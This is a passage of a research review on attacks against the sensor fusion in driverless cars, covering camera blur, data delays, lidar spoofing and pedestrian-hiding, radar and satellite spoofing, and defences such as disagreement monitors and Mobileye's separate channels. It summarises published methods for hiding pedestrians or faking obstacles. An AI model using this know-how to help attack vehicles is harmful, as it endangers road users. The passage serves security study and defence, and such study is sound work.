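Little of this research has dealt with fusion. Of the 48 studies in the survey by Khan and colleagues, 41 altered what a sensor receives and only six interfered with the stage where the software combines the data. Several papers that attack one sensor recommend fusion as the remedy, often without testing whether it would have stopped the attack they describe.

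The most direct evidence concerns cameras combined with radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published camera-radar designs on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Two detect objects and three estimate distances. The researchers disturbed one sensor at a time and used no knowledge of the networks' internals. They disturbed the camera with three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and a distortion like that of an extra lens. They disturbed the radar by giving its points wrong distances, adding false points or deleting real ones.

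The camera disturbances did much more damage. The weakest vertical motion blur cut the two object detectors' mean average precision by 14 and 20 per cent, and the strongest cut both by about 25 per cent. The weakest blur also raised the average errors of the three distance-estimation designs by roughly 50, 100 and 250 per cent. The largest increase was from 2.0 to 7.2 metres.

By contrast, when the researchers deleted 70 per cent of the radar points, the object detectors' precision fell by only about 3 per cent. Radar distance errors of 200 per cent reduced the detectors' precision by 4 and 8 per cent, and raised the distance estimators' errors by 13 to 21 per cent.

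Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to designs that depend mainly on the camera. An image contains millions of pixels, while the radar in these recordings supplies only a few scattered points. The object detectors commonly use the camera to propose where objects are, then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. They also give the remaining points a learned confidence weight, and when this is low they rely almost entirely on the camera. These steps remove false radar points very well, but a radar echo from the broken-down van may be ignored if the camera software never proposed a van.

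The radar results can therefore be misleading. A system that barely reacts when it loses most of its radar data is hard to attack through the radar, but it also gains little from the radar. If an attack deceives the camera and causes a crash, a car with such software might behave much like a camera-only car, even though it has radar. The radar on the Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian may have had a similarly small role, though nobody outside the company knows.

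These figures may understate the camera's influence. The researchers altered only the images from the front camera, one of six on nuScenes cars that face in different directions. In most of the camera tests, the losses of both object detectors levelled off near 25 per cent, however strong the disturbance became. By then the software may have lost nearly everything in front of the car, while the objects it still detected on the other sides kept the average up.

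There are also reasons for caution about the results. Blur degrades a picture without adding anything false, so the tests show more about blinding a camera than about deceiving it. An attacker could cause the motion blurs with sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, but the ordinary blurs resemble the effect of dust on a lens. The radar disturbances were also crude, since randomly scattered points are easier to discard than a group that moves like a car. The radars in these recordings are sparse by current standards, and the network might give more weight to newer high-resolution radars.

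### Delaying one sensor

Not all fusion models depend most on the camera. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that delays one sensor's data without altering the readings, so that the software combines views from different moments. In an early-fusion camera-lidar model, delaying the lidar by a single frame cut average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100, while delaying the camera by five frames changed it by only 0.1. In a model that tracks objects over time, a three-frame camera delay cut tracking accuracy from 82.1 to 22.1, while lidar delays had little effect.

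Some of the fall in detection probably comes from strict scoring. The recordings have about ten frames a second, and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres closer to a parked car ahead in a tenth of a second. If the parked car is 4 metres long, its old and new boxes overlap by about half, while the benchmark normally requires 70 per cent. The software may have detected many of these cars but put them slightly in the wrong place. Longer delays have more serious effects. In a driving simulator, a car using Autoware and old lidar data hit an oncoming truck in one scene and braked for a vehicle that had already passed in another.

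To carry out DejaVu, an attacker needs access to the car's internal network and considerable knowledge of how it works, so it is an intrusion of the kind that the Michigan State framework covers, unlike an attack that alters something beside a road. The researchers tested it on recorded data, on a bench with three small computers and in the simulator, but not on a vehicle. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no production system yet used the models they had attacked, but Shahriar and colleagues report that BEVFusion, in the version whose score had fallen to 0.553, is now widely used in industrial driving software, including Autoware.

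### Beaten is not the same as useless

These results show that a car with several sensors can be fooled, but they don't show that fusion is useless. Thieves can defeat a steering lock, yet British thieves turned to older cars without one. Fusion reduces the opportunity for an attack if it leaves fewer people able to carry it out, raises its cost or makes it less reliable, compared with the same attack on a car that has only cameras.

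| Study | Sensors combined | What the attacker affects | What the attack requires | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Camera, lidar | Both | Full knowledge of the software | Both sensors on a model road; collisions in simulation |
| Cheng and colleagues | Camera, lidar | Camera | Full knowledge of the software | Recorded drives |
| Zhu and colleagues | Camera, lidar, radar | All three | Objects designed in advance and kept in position | Full-size test car |
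| Zhou and colleagues | Camera, radar | One at a time | No knowledge of the software | Recorded drives |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Camera, lidar | Timing of the data | Access to the car's internal network | Bench and driving simulator |

The largest obstacle for most attackers is not knowing enough about the system. Cao's and Cheng's teams had the networks, so they could compute how each small change would affect the output. That access is realistic for open-source software, but with a commercial car, an attacker would first have to extract the software. Researchers have done this with Tesla's Autopilot, but few vandals could. Most of the published sign attacks failed on cars already on sale, even though they needed to fool only a camera.

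Cao and colleagues found that an object designed for one pairing of networks fooled another about 75 per cent of the time. But they made the four pairings from two camera networks and two lidar networks, so an attack often had to carry over to only one unfamiliar network. The scale-model test of such transfer used the same camera network in both pairings. The 75 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how well an object would work against another company's car.

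The survey by Khan and colleagues offers some indirect evidence for fusion. In the survey, attacks that need no inside knowledge mostly target cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume the attacker has such knowledge and often need specialised equipment. If a car's software requires an attacker to fool the lidar as well as the camera, far fewer people should be able to do it.

Cao and colleagues also had to do extra work to fool both cameras and lidar. They couldn't simply combine an existing camera attack with an existing lidar attack, so they developed a new method. They used a model road because making their cone at full size was beyond a university laboratory's budget. Against a camera-only car, the lidar half of their work would have been unnecessary. This advantage of combining sensors may not last, however. Once somebody has designed an object that works, others can copy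 it without understanding it, and it may fool every car with the same software until the manufacturer changes the networks.

The camera-only attacks are harder to answer in this way. Lidar made the attack with a pattern on the vehicle little or no harder. Three of the five models resisted the background pattern, but the retraining experiment suggests that their image network protected them, not the lidar. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an attacker didn't need to know which networks the car used.

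None of the studies tests the same attack on the same system with and without the extra sensor, a comparison that would show how much protection the sensor gives. Zhou and colleagues come closest, since they could have blanked out the radar altogether and then blurred the images again. Equal losses would have shown that the radar gave no protection, while much larger losses would have shown that it helped even in a camera-dominated design. Without that baseline, a 25 per cent loss could mean either.

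Most of the tests also leave out how the car responds. In recorded drives, nothing on the road reacts to the software's mistakes, and the software never has to brake. A score averaged over frames doesn't show whether the software misses a pedestrian in one frame in four, which tracking could correct, or for two seconds when the car should be slowing down. Full-scale road tests would show this, but they are expensive and dangerous, and universities rarely have a suitable car.

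The evidence indicates that an additional sensor makes it harder to hide an object if the software can act on that sensor's data alone. The added sensor makes little difference if another sensor's data can outweigh its data or prevent the software from considering it.

### Giving each sensor the weight it deserves

Zhou and colleagues propose that fusion software should continuously estimate each sensor's reliability and adjust that sensor's influence accordingly. They describe this as a set of design principles and did not build or test it.

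In a simplified version, the camera software gives a probability of 0.05 that there is a van ahead, the radar software gives 0.80, and the car brakes when the weighted average exceeds 0.5. With fixed weights of 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar, the average is 0.125 and the car doesn't brake. If the system detects that the image is blurred and changes the weights to 0.3 for the camera and 0.7 for the radar, the average rises to 0.575 and the car brakes. The weights can also vary across the scene, so that a distortion in one corner of the image doesn't reduce the camera's influence everywhere.

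Blur is easier to handle because the software can detect it from the image. If the picture is sharp but the van has been disguised, the camera network may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, so they add cross-checks between the sensors. When the camera and radar both measure the distance to a point, the software divides the difference between the two distances by the sum of the sensors' typical errors. If the camera measures 50 metres, give or take 4, and the radar measures 46, give or take 1, the result is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, which is ordinary disagreement. If the camera measures 60 metres and the radar measures 40, with the same typical errors, the result is 4, and something is probably wrong.

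Comparing distances requires a measurement from each sensor, and a projected pedestrian produces no radar echo. The software would instead have to compare which parts of the road each sensor reports as occupied, as the researchers suggest, but radar often misses real people too. They also suggest comparing the relative speeds that radar measures with the motion in successive images, which could expose a picture of a moving car on a stationary surface.

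Disagreement alone doesn't identify the faulty sensor. A camera probability of 0.05 and a radar probability of 0.80 could come from a disguised van, but also from a bridge that the radar can't distinguish from a van. Better arithmetic doesn't answer Musk's question of which sensor to believe. Zhou and colleagues propose an optional check in which the software predicts the current scene from the last few moments and the car's own movement, then compares how far each sensor departs from the prediction. If a van that both sensors had been tracking suddenly vanishes from the images, the camera becomes the suspect.

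Comparing sensor readings with a prediction from earlier fused results works for an attack that begins while the sensors are already recording the scene. If a van was disguised from the start and the earlier results left it out, the prediction will leave it out too, and the radar's correct report will look like the anomaly. The prediction will also miss a child who runs out from behind a parked car, and the software must not treat the detection of that child as a sensor fault.

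For severe cases, the researchers propose switching away from the suspect sensor. The system could produce results from the camera alone, mainly from radar or from both, and would switch between these paths as its estimates of reliability changed. The radar path could keep the car from hitting the vehicle ahead but couldn't detect a red light, so a driverless car would have to use it mainly to slow down and stop safely. An attacker may also try to force a switch to the radar path by dazzling the camera, so that a false radar signal no longer has to match a camera image. Switching is therefore safer if the car also slows down and leaves more space, as Shahriar and colleagues recommend when confidence is low.

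Their other remedies are specific to timing. Sensors could sign the time of each reading and number the readings in order, so that the software can reject old data with a new timestamp. The software could also compare the car's movement as measured by the lidar with its movement as measured by the wheels and motion sensors. Signatures wouldn't have stopped any of the attacks that used physical objects, because the sensors in those attacks accurately reported what reached them, and on time.

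Zhou and colleagues propose training the software on clean data, data with one sensor disturbed and data with one sensor missing, so that it learns when to distrust a sensor. The correct answer is known during training, so the software can learn which of the three paths would have given the smallest error. They want any such system tested on disturbances that were not in its training data, because otherwise it may only learn to recognise a particular kind of blur. They also ask for tests with moderate disturbances, which had already caused serious losses in their own results, and for a record of whether the system shifted away from the disturbed sensor. A late-fusion design with separate channels needs less of this training because the camera's errors never enter the other channel's list, but its designers still have to decide which list to use.

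## False signals sent to lidar, radar and satellite positioning

If a car relies more on lidar than on its cameras, an attacker gains more by faking lidar readings and less by changing what its cameras see. Radar also becomes a more valuable target if the car relies on it more, as does satellite positioning if the car takes its speed limits from a map. All three receive signals from outside the car, and attackers can send false ones. Researchers have spoofed each of them. Relying less on cameras therefore reduces the opportunity for attacks only if these systems are harder to fool than cameras and remain so as attackers improve.

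### How a false pulse changes a lidar scan

Each nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of delay adds 15 centimetres to the distance a lidar measures, so the echo from a wall 60 metres away arrives after 400 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 200 nanoseconds and is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records a point 30 metres away in the direction it was measuring at that moment. Lidars on cars commonly keep only the strongest return from each pulse, so the point on the wall disappears. An attacker can create a false car by adding enough points in the shape of its rear, or hide a real pedestrian by moving the points away from that person.

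The difficulty in spoofing lidar is timing the false pulses. In a 2015 demonstration, the attackers' device relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it, so the false points always appeared farther away than the device. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) recount in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that later attackers placed points very close to the car by predicting when the lidar would fire next.

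Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used fake lidar points to make detection software report vehicles that weren't there. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points, but their equipment could fake only about 60. They therefore looked for small patterns of points that the software's neural network would mistake for a vehicle, which required full knowledge of the network. Sun and colleagues faked about 200 points and did not need that knowledge. Their device was at most 5 metres from a stationary lidar.

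*You Can't See Me*, a 2023 paper by a team led by Cao, describes an attack that hides objects instead. Most lidars discard points that appear very close to the sensor, because measurements there are unreliable. The attack moved all of an object's points into that zone, so the lidar discarded them. It hid pedestrians and vehicles from Baidu's Apollo software more than 95 per cent of the time, but the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the range was 10 metres.

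### What timing randomisation and pulse coding changed

Nearly all of this work used one lidar model from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine models, six of them from a newer generation. On the 2016 model, with better equipment, they could place more than 6,000 false points in a shape of their choice, such as a car or a person. With that many points, an attacker no longer needs to find a weakness in the neural network. But they could not control the shape on any other model they studied.

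Newer lidars have two features that manufacturers added to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars. With timing randomisation, the lidar slightly varies when it fires. An attacker who mispredicts the firing time by 100 nanoseconds misplaces a point by 15 metres, so the fake car appears as scattered points. With pulse coding, also called fingerprinting, the lidar sends pairs of pulses with a changing gap between them and accepts only returns with the right gap.

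Neither timing randomisation nor pulse coding kept out every false point. On the lidars with timing randomisation, from 28 to more than 19,000 false points got through, depending on the model. On the lidar with pulse coding, 113 got through, about 2 per cent of the points the attack tried to change. However, none of these points formed a shape the attacker had chosen, so the features largely prevented an attacker from creating a particular false object.

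Firing lidar pulses at random times protects less well against attacks that hide real objects than against attacks that add fake ones. Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack that floods the lidar with rapid pulses, making each real point jump to a random distance or disappear. The attack does not need to predict when the lidar will fire, so random timing does not stop it. At ranges up to 10 metres, it removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. Missing a pedestrian is usually a worse error for a driving system than detecting an object that isn't there.

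### A hidden pedestrian at 60 km/h

All these tests used stationary or very slow targets, but an attacker on a real road has to keep a laser aimed at a small, fast-moving sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that could do this from 110 metres away. A person drove the target car along a private road at up to 60 km/h, past a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

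The flooding attack hid the pedestrian from a lidar with timing randomisation in every frame while the car was 30 to 70 metres away, and in 96 per cent of frames at 20 to 30 metres. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop once it starts braking, so detecting the pedestrian within that distance would be too late to avoid a collision. The attack was no less reliable at higher speeds, although the team made only four runs at each speed.

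Pulse coding was a bigger obstacle to the flooding attack, which removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from two lidars with coding in stationary tests. A new version that uses partial knowledge of how the lidar scans removed 96 to 100 per cent. The old attack worked on a third lidar because its code was so simple.

The new attack was less convincing on the road. At 60 km/h, it succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, 87 per cent of the time between 30 and 40 metres, and 50 per cent of the time between 20 and 30 metres. But even without an attack, the software detected the pedestrian only 49 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres, so if success means that the software missed the pedestrian, the attack made no difference at that distance. The results at longer distances are more meaningful because the software detected the pedestrian every time beyond 50 metres when there was no attack.

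Sato and colleagues also tested a small automated vehicle running Autoware. At 5 km/h it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a false wall. The vehicle used an older lidar and detected obstacles by lidar alone, so the test can't support their inference that driverless cars rely too heavily on lidar for other sensors to protect them. It does show that a vehicle is still open to attack if its designers replace dependence on cameras with dependence on lidar.

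### The limits of a better code

Lengthening the code with more pulses either raises the laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, or divides the same power among more pulses, which shortens the lidar's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) describes a lidar chip that instead randomly varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. If an attacker's pulses matched the gap one time in five and the strengths one time in five, they would match both only one time in 25.

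A code lets the lidar reject a false pulse, but it can't restore a real echo that the attacker's light has drowned out. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier findings that none of the existing features prevents serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. It adds that nobody can tell false points from real ones by examining the finished point cloud.

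Sato and colleagues are more optimistic about detection because a flooded scan has an unusually random pattern. Both views can be right, since software may be able to tell that part of a scan is unreliable without being able to tell which points are real. The car could then slow down to protect the pedestrian, but an attacker could use that safeguard to stop the car, as with a dazzled camera.

### False points that match the picture

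A camera should be able to expose a false lidar object, because the image shows an empty road where the lidar reports a car. The frustum attack avoids this mismatch by using a real car that both sensors can detect.

From the image alone, the car could be anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the lens and passes through the edges of the detection box. A section of such a pyramid is called a frustum. Suppose the real car is 40 metres ahead and the attacker's false lidar points put it at 20 metres, inside the same pyramid. The false points will pass a software check of whether the lidar's object fits inside the camera's box.

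Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked against six perception designs, some using lidar alone and others combining it with a camera, including by feature-level fusion. It also evaded three specialised defences. Even when a system requires both sensors to agree, the attack can succeed by falsifying only the lidar data, because the camera correctly detects a car and so helps to confirm the wrong distance.

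### When lidar becomes the critical sensor

*What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by a group led from Duke University, studies an attacker who tampers with lidar data from inside the sensor, for example through a malicious update or a part altered in the supply chain. The attacker has no access to the driving software but can read and change that one sensor's data, so the results don't show what someone with a laser at the roadside could do.

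The study concludes that attacks on the camera alone have little effect on safety in a car with several sensors. The researchers based this on a test of tracking software that combines camera and lidar detections. Tracking hardly changed when they shifted the camera's bounding boxes at random, typically by 100 pixels, but became much worse when they shifted the lidar's objects, typically by only half a metre. The software took its distances from the lidar, and with lidar alone it performed within 8.5 per cent of its performance with both sensors.

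Designed attacks differ from random errors, though. The camera-only attack by Cheng and colleagues hid a vehicle from models that used feature-level fusion. In the systems Hallyburton and colleagues examined, the camera mostly added information about objects that the lidar had already located. Because the camera has little influence in such designs, camera attacks have little effect and lidar attacks have a large one.

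In a simulator, an attacker tampered with the lidar data and made a car running Apollo's camera-lidar software brake hard for an object that wasn't there. When the attacker replayed recorded lidar data backwards, the car hit a stopped vehicle.

#### Two defences and what they cost

The Duke group's first defence is a disagreement monitor. Tracking software scores each object by the logarithm of the odds that it is real. Each detection raises the score, and each miss lowers it by adding the negative number ln(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that the sensor normally detects a real object.

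Suppose a false object gains 1 point from the lidar in every frame, while the camera, which detects half of real objects, misses it and subtracts 0.69. The total still rises by 0.31 per frame and reaches 3.1 after ten frames. If the odds were even at the start, that corresponds to a probability of about 96 per cent that the object is real, even though the camera has never detected it. But the monitor also keeps a separate score for each sensor. Here the lidar's score would be 10 and the camera's −6.9, and the monitor would reject the object because the gap is too large.

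The monitor is less effective against the frustum attack, because the camera keeps detecting the real car and its score stays high. The second defence therefore estimates distance from the camera image too. A car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 2.6 degrees of the view at 40 metres and about 5.2 degrees at 20 metres, so its apparent size helps reveal the false distance. The software tracks objects separately for each sensor before combining the tracks. A camera track at 40 metres would not match a lidar track at 20 metres.

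The researchers tested four designs on recorded drives from two public collections. These are the results for the one called KITTI:

| Design | Scenes with false danger, false-object attack | Scenes with false danger, frustum attack | Extra missed objects per frame, removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 97% | 65% | 0.49 |
| Camera and lidar | 56% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Camera and lidar with monitor | 25% | 35% | 0.42 |
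| Separate tracking | 3% | 0% | 0.43 |

Adding a camera helped against false objects, and both defences helped further. The last column shows that with ordinary camera-lidar fusion, the removal attack caused an average of only 0.06 extra missed objects per frame, because the software could keep tracking an object using the camera. But both defences raised this to more than 0.4, almost as high as with no camera. They discard as false any object that only one sensor detects, which is the "both" rule from the first section. An attacker who deletes a pedestrian from the lidar data can thus make the software reject the camera's correct detection.

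The study's safety measure leaves out this danger because it counts only scenes that the software wrongly classifies as unsafe. The summary of the results is also somewhat generous, putting separate tracking below 5 per cent for all the attacks when the full results include 14 per cent for the backwards replay on KITTI. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that their defences can't distinguish an added object from a deleted one.

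### Several lidars on one car

More lidars could also help, since an attacker who floods the roof lidar may leave the others unaffected. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, using a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a car and a district of Tokyo. They gave the car one, two or three lidars with almost identical views and simulated two published removal attacks on the central one.

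At full strength, one attack hid about 75 per cent fewer vehicles when the car had two lidars instead of one, and about 83 per cent fewer when it had three. For the other attack, the reductions were about 65 and 83 per cent. The reductions for pedestrians were also large, but they mean little because the software with one lidar detected fewer than 5 per cent of pedestrians even without an attack.

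Autoware merges the points from all the lidars before detecting objects, so an unaffected lidar fills the gap left by the attack. This works like the "either" rule. Merging doesn't remove false points, so it doesn't help against attacks that create false objects.

The simulated attacker could also affect only one sensor. The two lidars sat about 7 centimetres apart, and a real beam aimed at one might well hit both. Sato and colleagues doubt that extra lidars help much. An attacker could use several devices, they argue, and manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping views because lidars interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues, however, say that many automated cars do have overlapping lidars. The benefit depends on the car's layout, and lidars placed well apart should be harder to attack together.

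### False radar echoes

Radar spoofing also uses false delays. If an attacker returns a copy of the radar's signal with an extra delay of 100 nanoseconds, an object seems 15 metres farther away. A small change in frequency alters its apparent speed. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that create false radar objects, hide real ones or change their apparent direction. Some attackers work out the radar's signal by observing it, and others use passive tags that need no transmitter. An attacker needs a signal strong enough to overwhelm the radar to hide an object by transmission, and precise control of the angle to create a false direction. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, false and hidden objects affect driving only if the car relies on radar alone. The camera-led designs that Zhou and colleagues tested would probably discard many false echoes, because they keep only radar points that fit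 something in the image. A design that gave radar priority over the camera would lack this protection.

### Moving the car on its own map

A satellite receiver works out its distance from several satellites by timing their signals. An error of 10 nanoseconds in one signal changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane. An attacker who transmits convincing copies of the signals with altered timing can therefore shift the position the receiver calculates. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a device that shifted the position slightly, so that the navigation system chose a different route. Steering is harder to influence because driverless cars usually combine satellite positioning with motion sensors and a comparison of the lidar scan with a detailed map.

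FusionRipper, an attack that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, published in 2020, exploits this combination. Suppose the car's position has a typical error of 5 centimetres when measured by lidar and 50 centimetres when measured by satellite. If the software weights each source by the inverse square of its error, the satellites count for about 1 per cent, and a false shift of 2 metres moves the estimate by only 2 centimetres. But if the lidar matches the map poorly for a few seconds and its estimated error rises to 1 metre, the satellites' share rises to 80 per cent. The same false shift then moves the estimate by 1.6 metres, enough to put a car over the edge of its lane. The attacker watches for such moments and then rapidly increases the false shift, without having to interfere with the lidar.

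Attackers can also target lidar positioning directly. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres in three widely used lidar positioning methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extended the attack to a wider range of surroundings, but found that motion sensors could help suppress the sudden jumps in position it causes. It also recommends lidars with timing randomisation, which should work well because the attack depends on placing false points accurately.

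Neither randomisation nor coding helps when the false points come from the lidar's own light. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), an ordinary flat mirror caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres on a recent car lidar with built-in protection against interference. The reflected pulses carry the right code because the lidar sent them, and the code doesn't show what path they took.

### Compared with altering a sign

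Most of the attacks in this section require more equipment, knowledge and time near the car than altering a sign does. The mirror attack is an exception.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a sign | One visit to the sign | Ordinary materials | Little to copy a change that works, much more to design one for a particular car |
| Hiding an object from lidar | A clear view of the car throughout | Purpose-built laser system, with tracking if the car is moving | Optics, electronics and sometimes knowledge of the lidar |
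| Sending false radar echoes | Within range of the radar throughout | Specialised transmitter | Signal processing |
| Sending false satellite signals | Within radio range throughout | Transmitter | Radio engineering, plus knowledge of the positioning software for FusionRipper |
| Tampering with lidar data | The supply chain, an update or the car's network | Computer | Intrusion into protected systems |
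| Misleading lidar positioning with a mirror | A place near the road | Ordinary mirror | Knowledge of how lidar positioning works |

In Clarke's terms, attacking lidar usually takes more effort than altering a sign. It may also carry more risk, since the equipment has to be present and working while the car passes. An altered sign stays in place after the attacker leaves and can affect every car that reads it. A laser system like the one in the road tests tracks one lidar at a time, and its builders call it costly. This probably rules out the vandals and pranksters who might deface a sign.

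It doesn't rule out a well-funded attacker who wants to discredit a driverless-taxi company, a motive suggested by Sato and colleagues. The skill required will probably fall as well. Sato's team published the design of its earlier equipment so that other researchers could reproduce its results, and the vehicle speed at which attacks had been demonstrated rose from 5 to 60 km/h in about two years. Infrared light is also invisible to passers-by.

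The extra difficulty improves security only if it applies to the easiest attack still available. Under the "either" rule, a hard-to-fool lidar makes it much harder to hide a pedestrian but doesn't prevent an attacker from stopping the car with a picture. If the designer instead gives the lidar priority over the camera, the picture no longer stops the car, but an attacker with a laser can hide a pedestrian whom the camera detects. This stops many unskilled attackers but gives a few skilled ones a more dangerous attack.

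## Mobileye's separate channels and Waymo's combined sensors

Companies that build driverless cars must decide what a car should do when its sensors disagree. Mobileye, the Israeli supplier whose camera systems researchers fooled with altered and projected signs, builds one complete picture of the road from cameras and another from radar and lidar, then compares them. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, combines data from overlapping cameras, lidars and radars.

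### Two pictures of the same road

Most driverless cars have several kinds of sensor but build a single model of their surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) calls such sensors complementary rather than redundant, because the car needs all of them to complete the model. In Mobileye's design, the cameras form one channel, the radar and lidar form the other, and each channel has to model the whole scene by itself. To check that each channel could work alone, Mobileye ran two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar.

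Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the camera channel as the "backbone" in the finished car, with the radar-lidar channel added to increase safety. The design therefore keeps the cameras' everyday role and aims to limit the harm caused by their errors.

Volkswagen uses Mobileye's system in the ID. Buzz AD, a driverless van. According to Mobileye, the version shown in 2023 had 13 cameras, four of them for parking, and nine lidars, three of them long-range. Flaherty also reports 13 cameras, plus five radars, in *VW details its self-driving ID.Buzz shuttle*.

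Mobileye has described more than one rule for comparing the channels. In an outline of its safety methods, Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. That is true only under the "either" rule, in which the car brakes if either channel detects an object, so it also brakes for each channel's false detections. If each channel falsely detects an object once in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about twice in 1,000 hours.

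In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar. The car brakes hard only if at least two of the three sensors indicate that it should, so an attacker has to fool two sensors to either cause or prevent hard braking.

Voting among three systems works for deciding whether to brake, but not for locating the lane, because the systems may give three slightly different answers. For such questions, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a primary system locates the lane and a guardian system checks its answer. The car uses that answer if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback system's answer otherwise.

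Suppose each system fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the others. The car gets the lane wrong in three cases:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer;
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too;
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each of the three cases requires two systems to fail and has a probability of about one in a million, so the total probability is about three in a million. An attacker also has to defeat two of the three systems. But if the primary and the guardian both use cameras, one misleading picture may defeat both.

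A manufacturer can also combine fusion with separate channels. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 normally drives on a fusion of all its sensors but also computes safety limits from each sensor channel separately. If the car breaks the limits from two or more channels, it switches to a safe fallback path. A van that an attacker had hidden from the camera could still trigger the switch if both the radar and the lidar detected it.

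### One picture from overlapping sensors

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and an array of microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). Cars with this system began driving without a safety driver in February 2026. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek.

| System | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
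|---|---|---|---|
| ID. Buzz AD with Mobileye's system | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |

Waymo has cut its number of cameras by more than half, but it doesn't necessarily rely on them less. Waymo (2026) explains that a new 17-megapixel camera lets fewer units cover the same view in more detail. The cameras still read signs and traffic-light colours. Short-range lidars complement the camera images with distances accurate to centimetres, which matter most near pedestrians and opening car doors. Radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in rain and snow. Microphones can often detect the direction of a siren before the vehicle is in view.

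According to Waymo, lidar and radar also provide a backup when something limits a camera's view, and learned models adjust how each sensor performs. But the company gives no rule for resolving disagreements between a camera and a lidar that are both working. The success of the laboratory attacks on fusion depended largely on how the targeted system resolved such disagreements, so the number of sensors on Waymo's cars doesn't show how they would respond to those attacks. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who are describing a competitor, label Waymo "lidar-centric". If they are right, false data from a camera may have little influence on Waymo's cars, while false data from a lidar may have a lot.

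They also argue against training one network on all the sensors together. In their simplified example, two signals, like lidar and radar, are easy to learn, and a third, like a camera image, is hard. Each is right 999 times in 1,000. The network soon learns to copy an easy signal, and after that only one example in 1,000 contains a mistake that learning the hard one could correct. Learning the hard signal therefore takes about 1,000 times as long as it would alone. Training separate networks and taking a majority vote avoids this problem.

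The result is a theorem about an artificial example. In the camera-radar designs that Zhou and colleagues tested, the networks relied on the camera, the opposite of what the example would suggest. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz direct their argument at Tesla, not Waymo, which they group with Mobileye among the companies that build a system from several parts.

### Getting to the side of the road

Shashua claims in *True Redundancy* that a car with separate channels can keep driving after one of them fails, while a car with a fused model has to stop immediately. Both parts of this claim seem too strong. Engineers can train a fused system to cope with a missing sensor, at least for long enough to pull over. And a Mobileye car that loses its cameras can't tell whether a traffic light is red, so it shouldn't continue its trip.

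The computers need a backup too. The ID. Buzz AD runs on four Mobileye chips divided between two control units. If one unit burns out, the other can get the van safely to the roadside or keep it moving slowly for a while, a Mobileye representative said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Waymo's cars have backup steering and braking, according to Automotive Dive.

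These backups respond to broken parts. A deceived camera and its control unit still run normally, so the car will start a safe stop only if a comparison between the sensors reveals the deception.

### How often two channels fail together

Mobileye's main argument for separate channels is that they need far less testing. It estimates that validating a fused system takes hundreds of millions of hours of driving data, and takes that much again after every software update. It says tens of thousands of hours are enough with separate channels.

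A short calculation gives figures of similar size. Suppose the aim is at most one dangerous miss in 100 million hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in *N* hours takes about 3*N* hours of testing without a failure, or 300 million hours here. If two independent channels each miss something dangerous with probability *p* = 0.0001 in any hour, both miss it with probability *p*², or one in 100 million. Each channel then needs only about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure.

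This saving depends on the channels being independent. If their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always fail together, the probability that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

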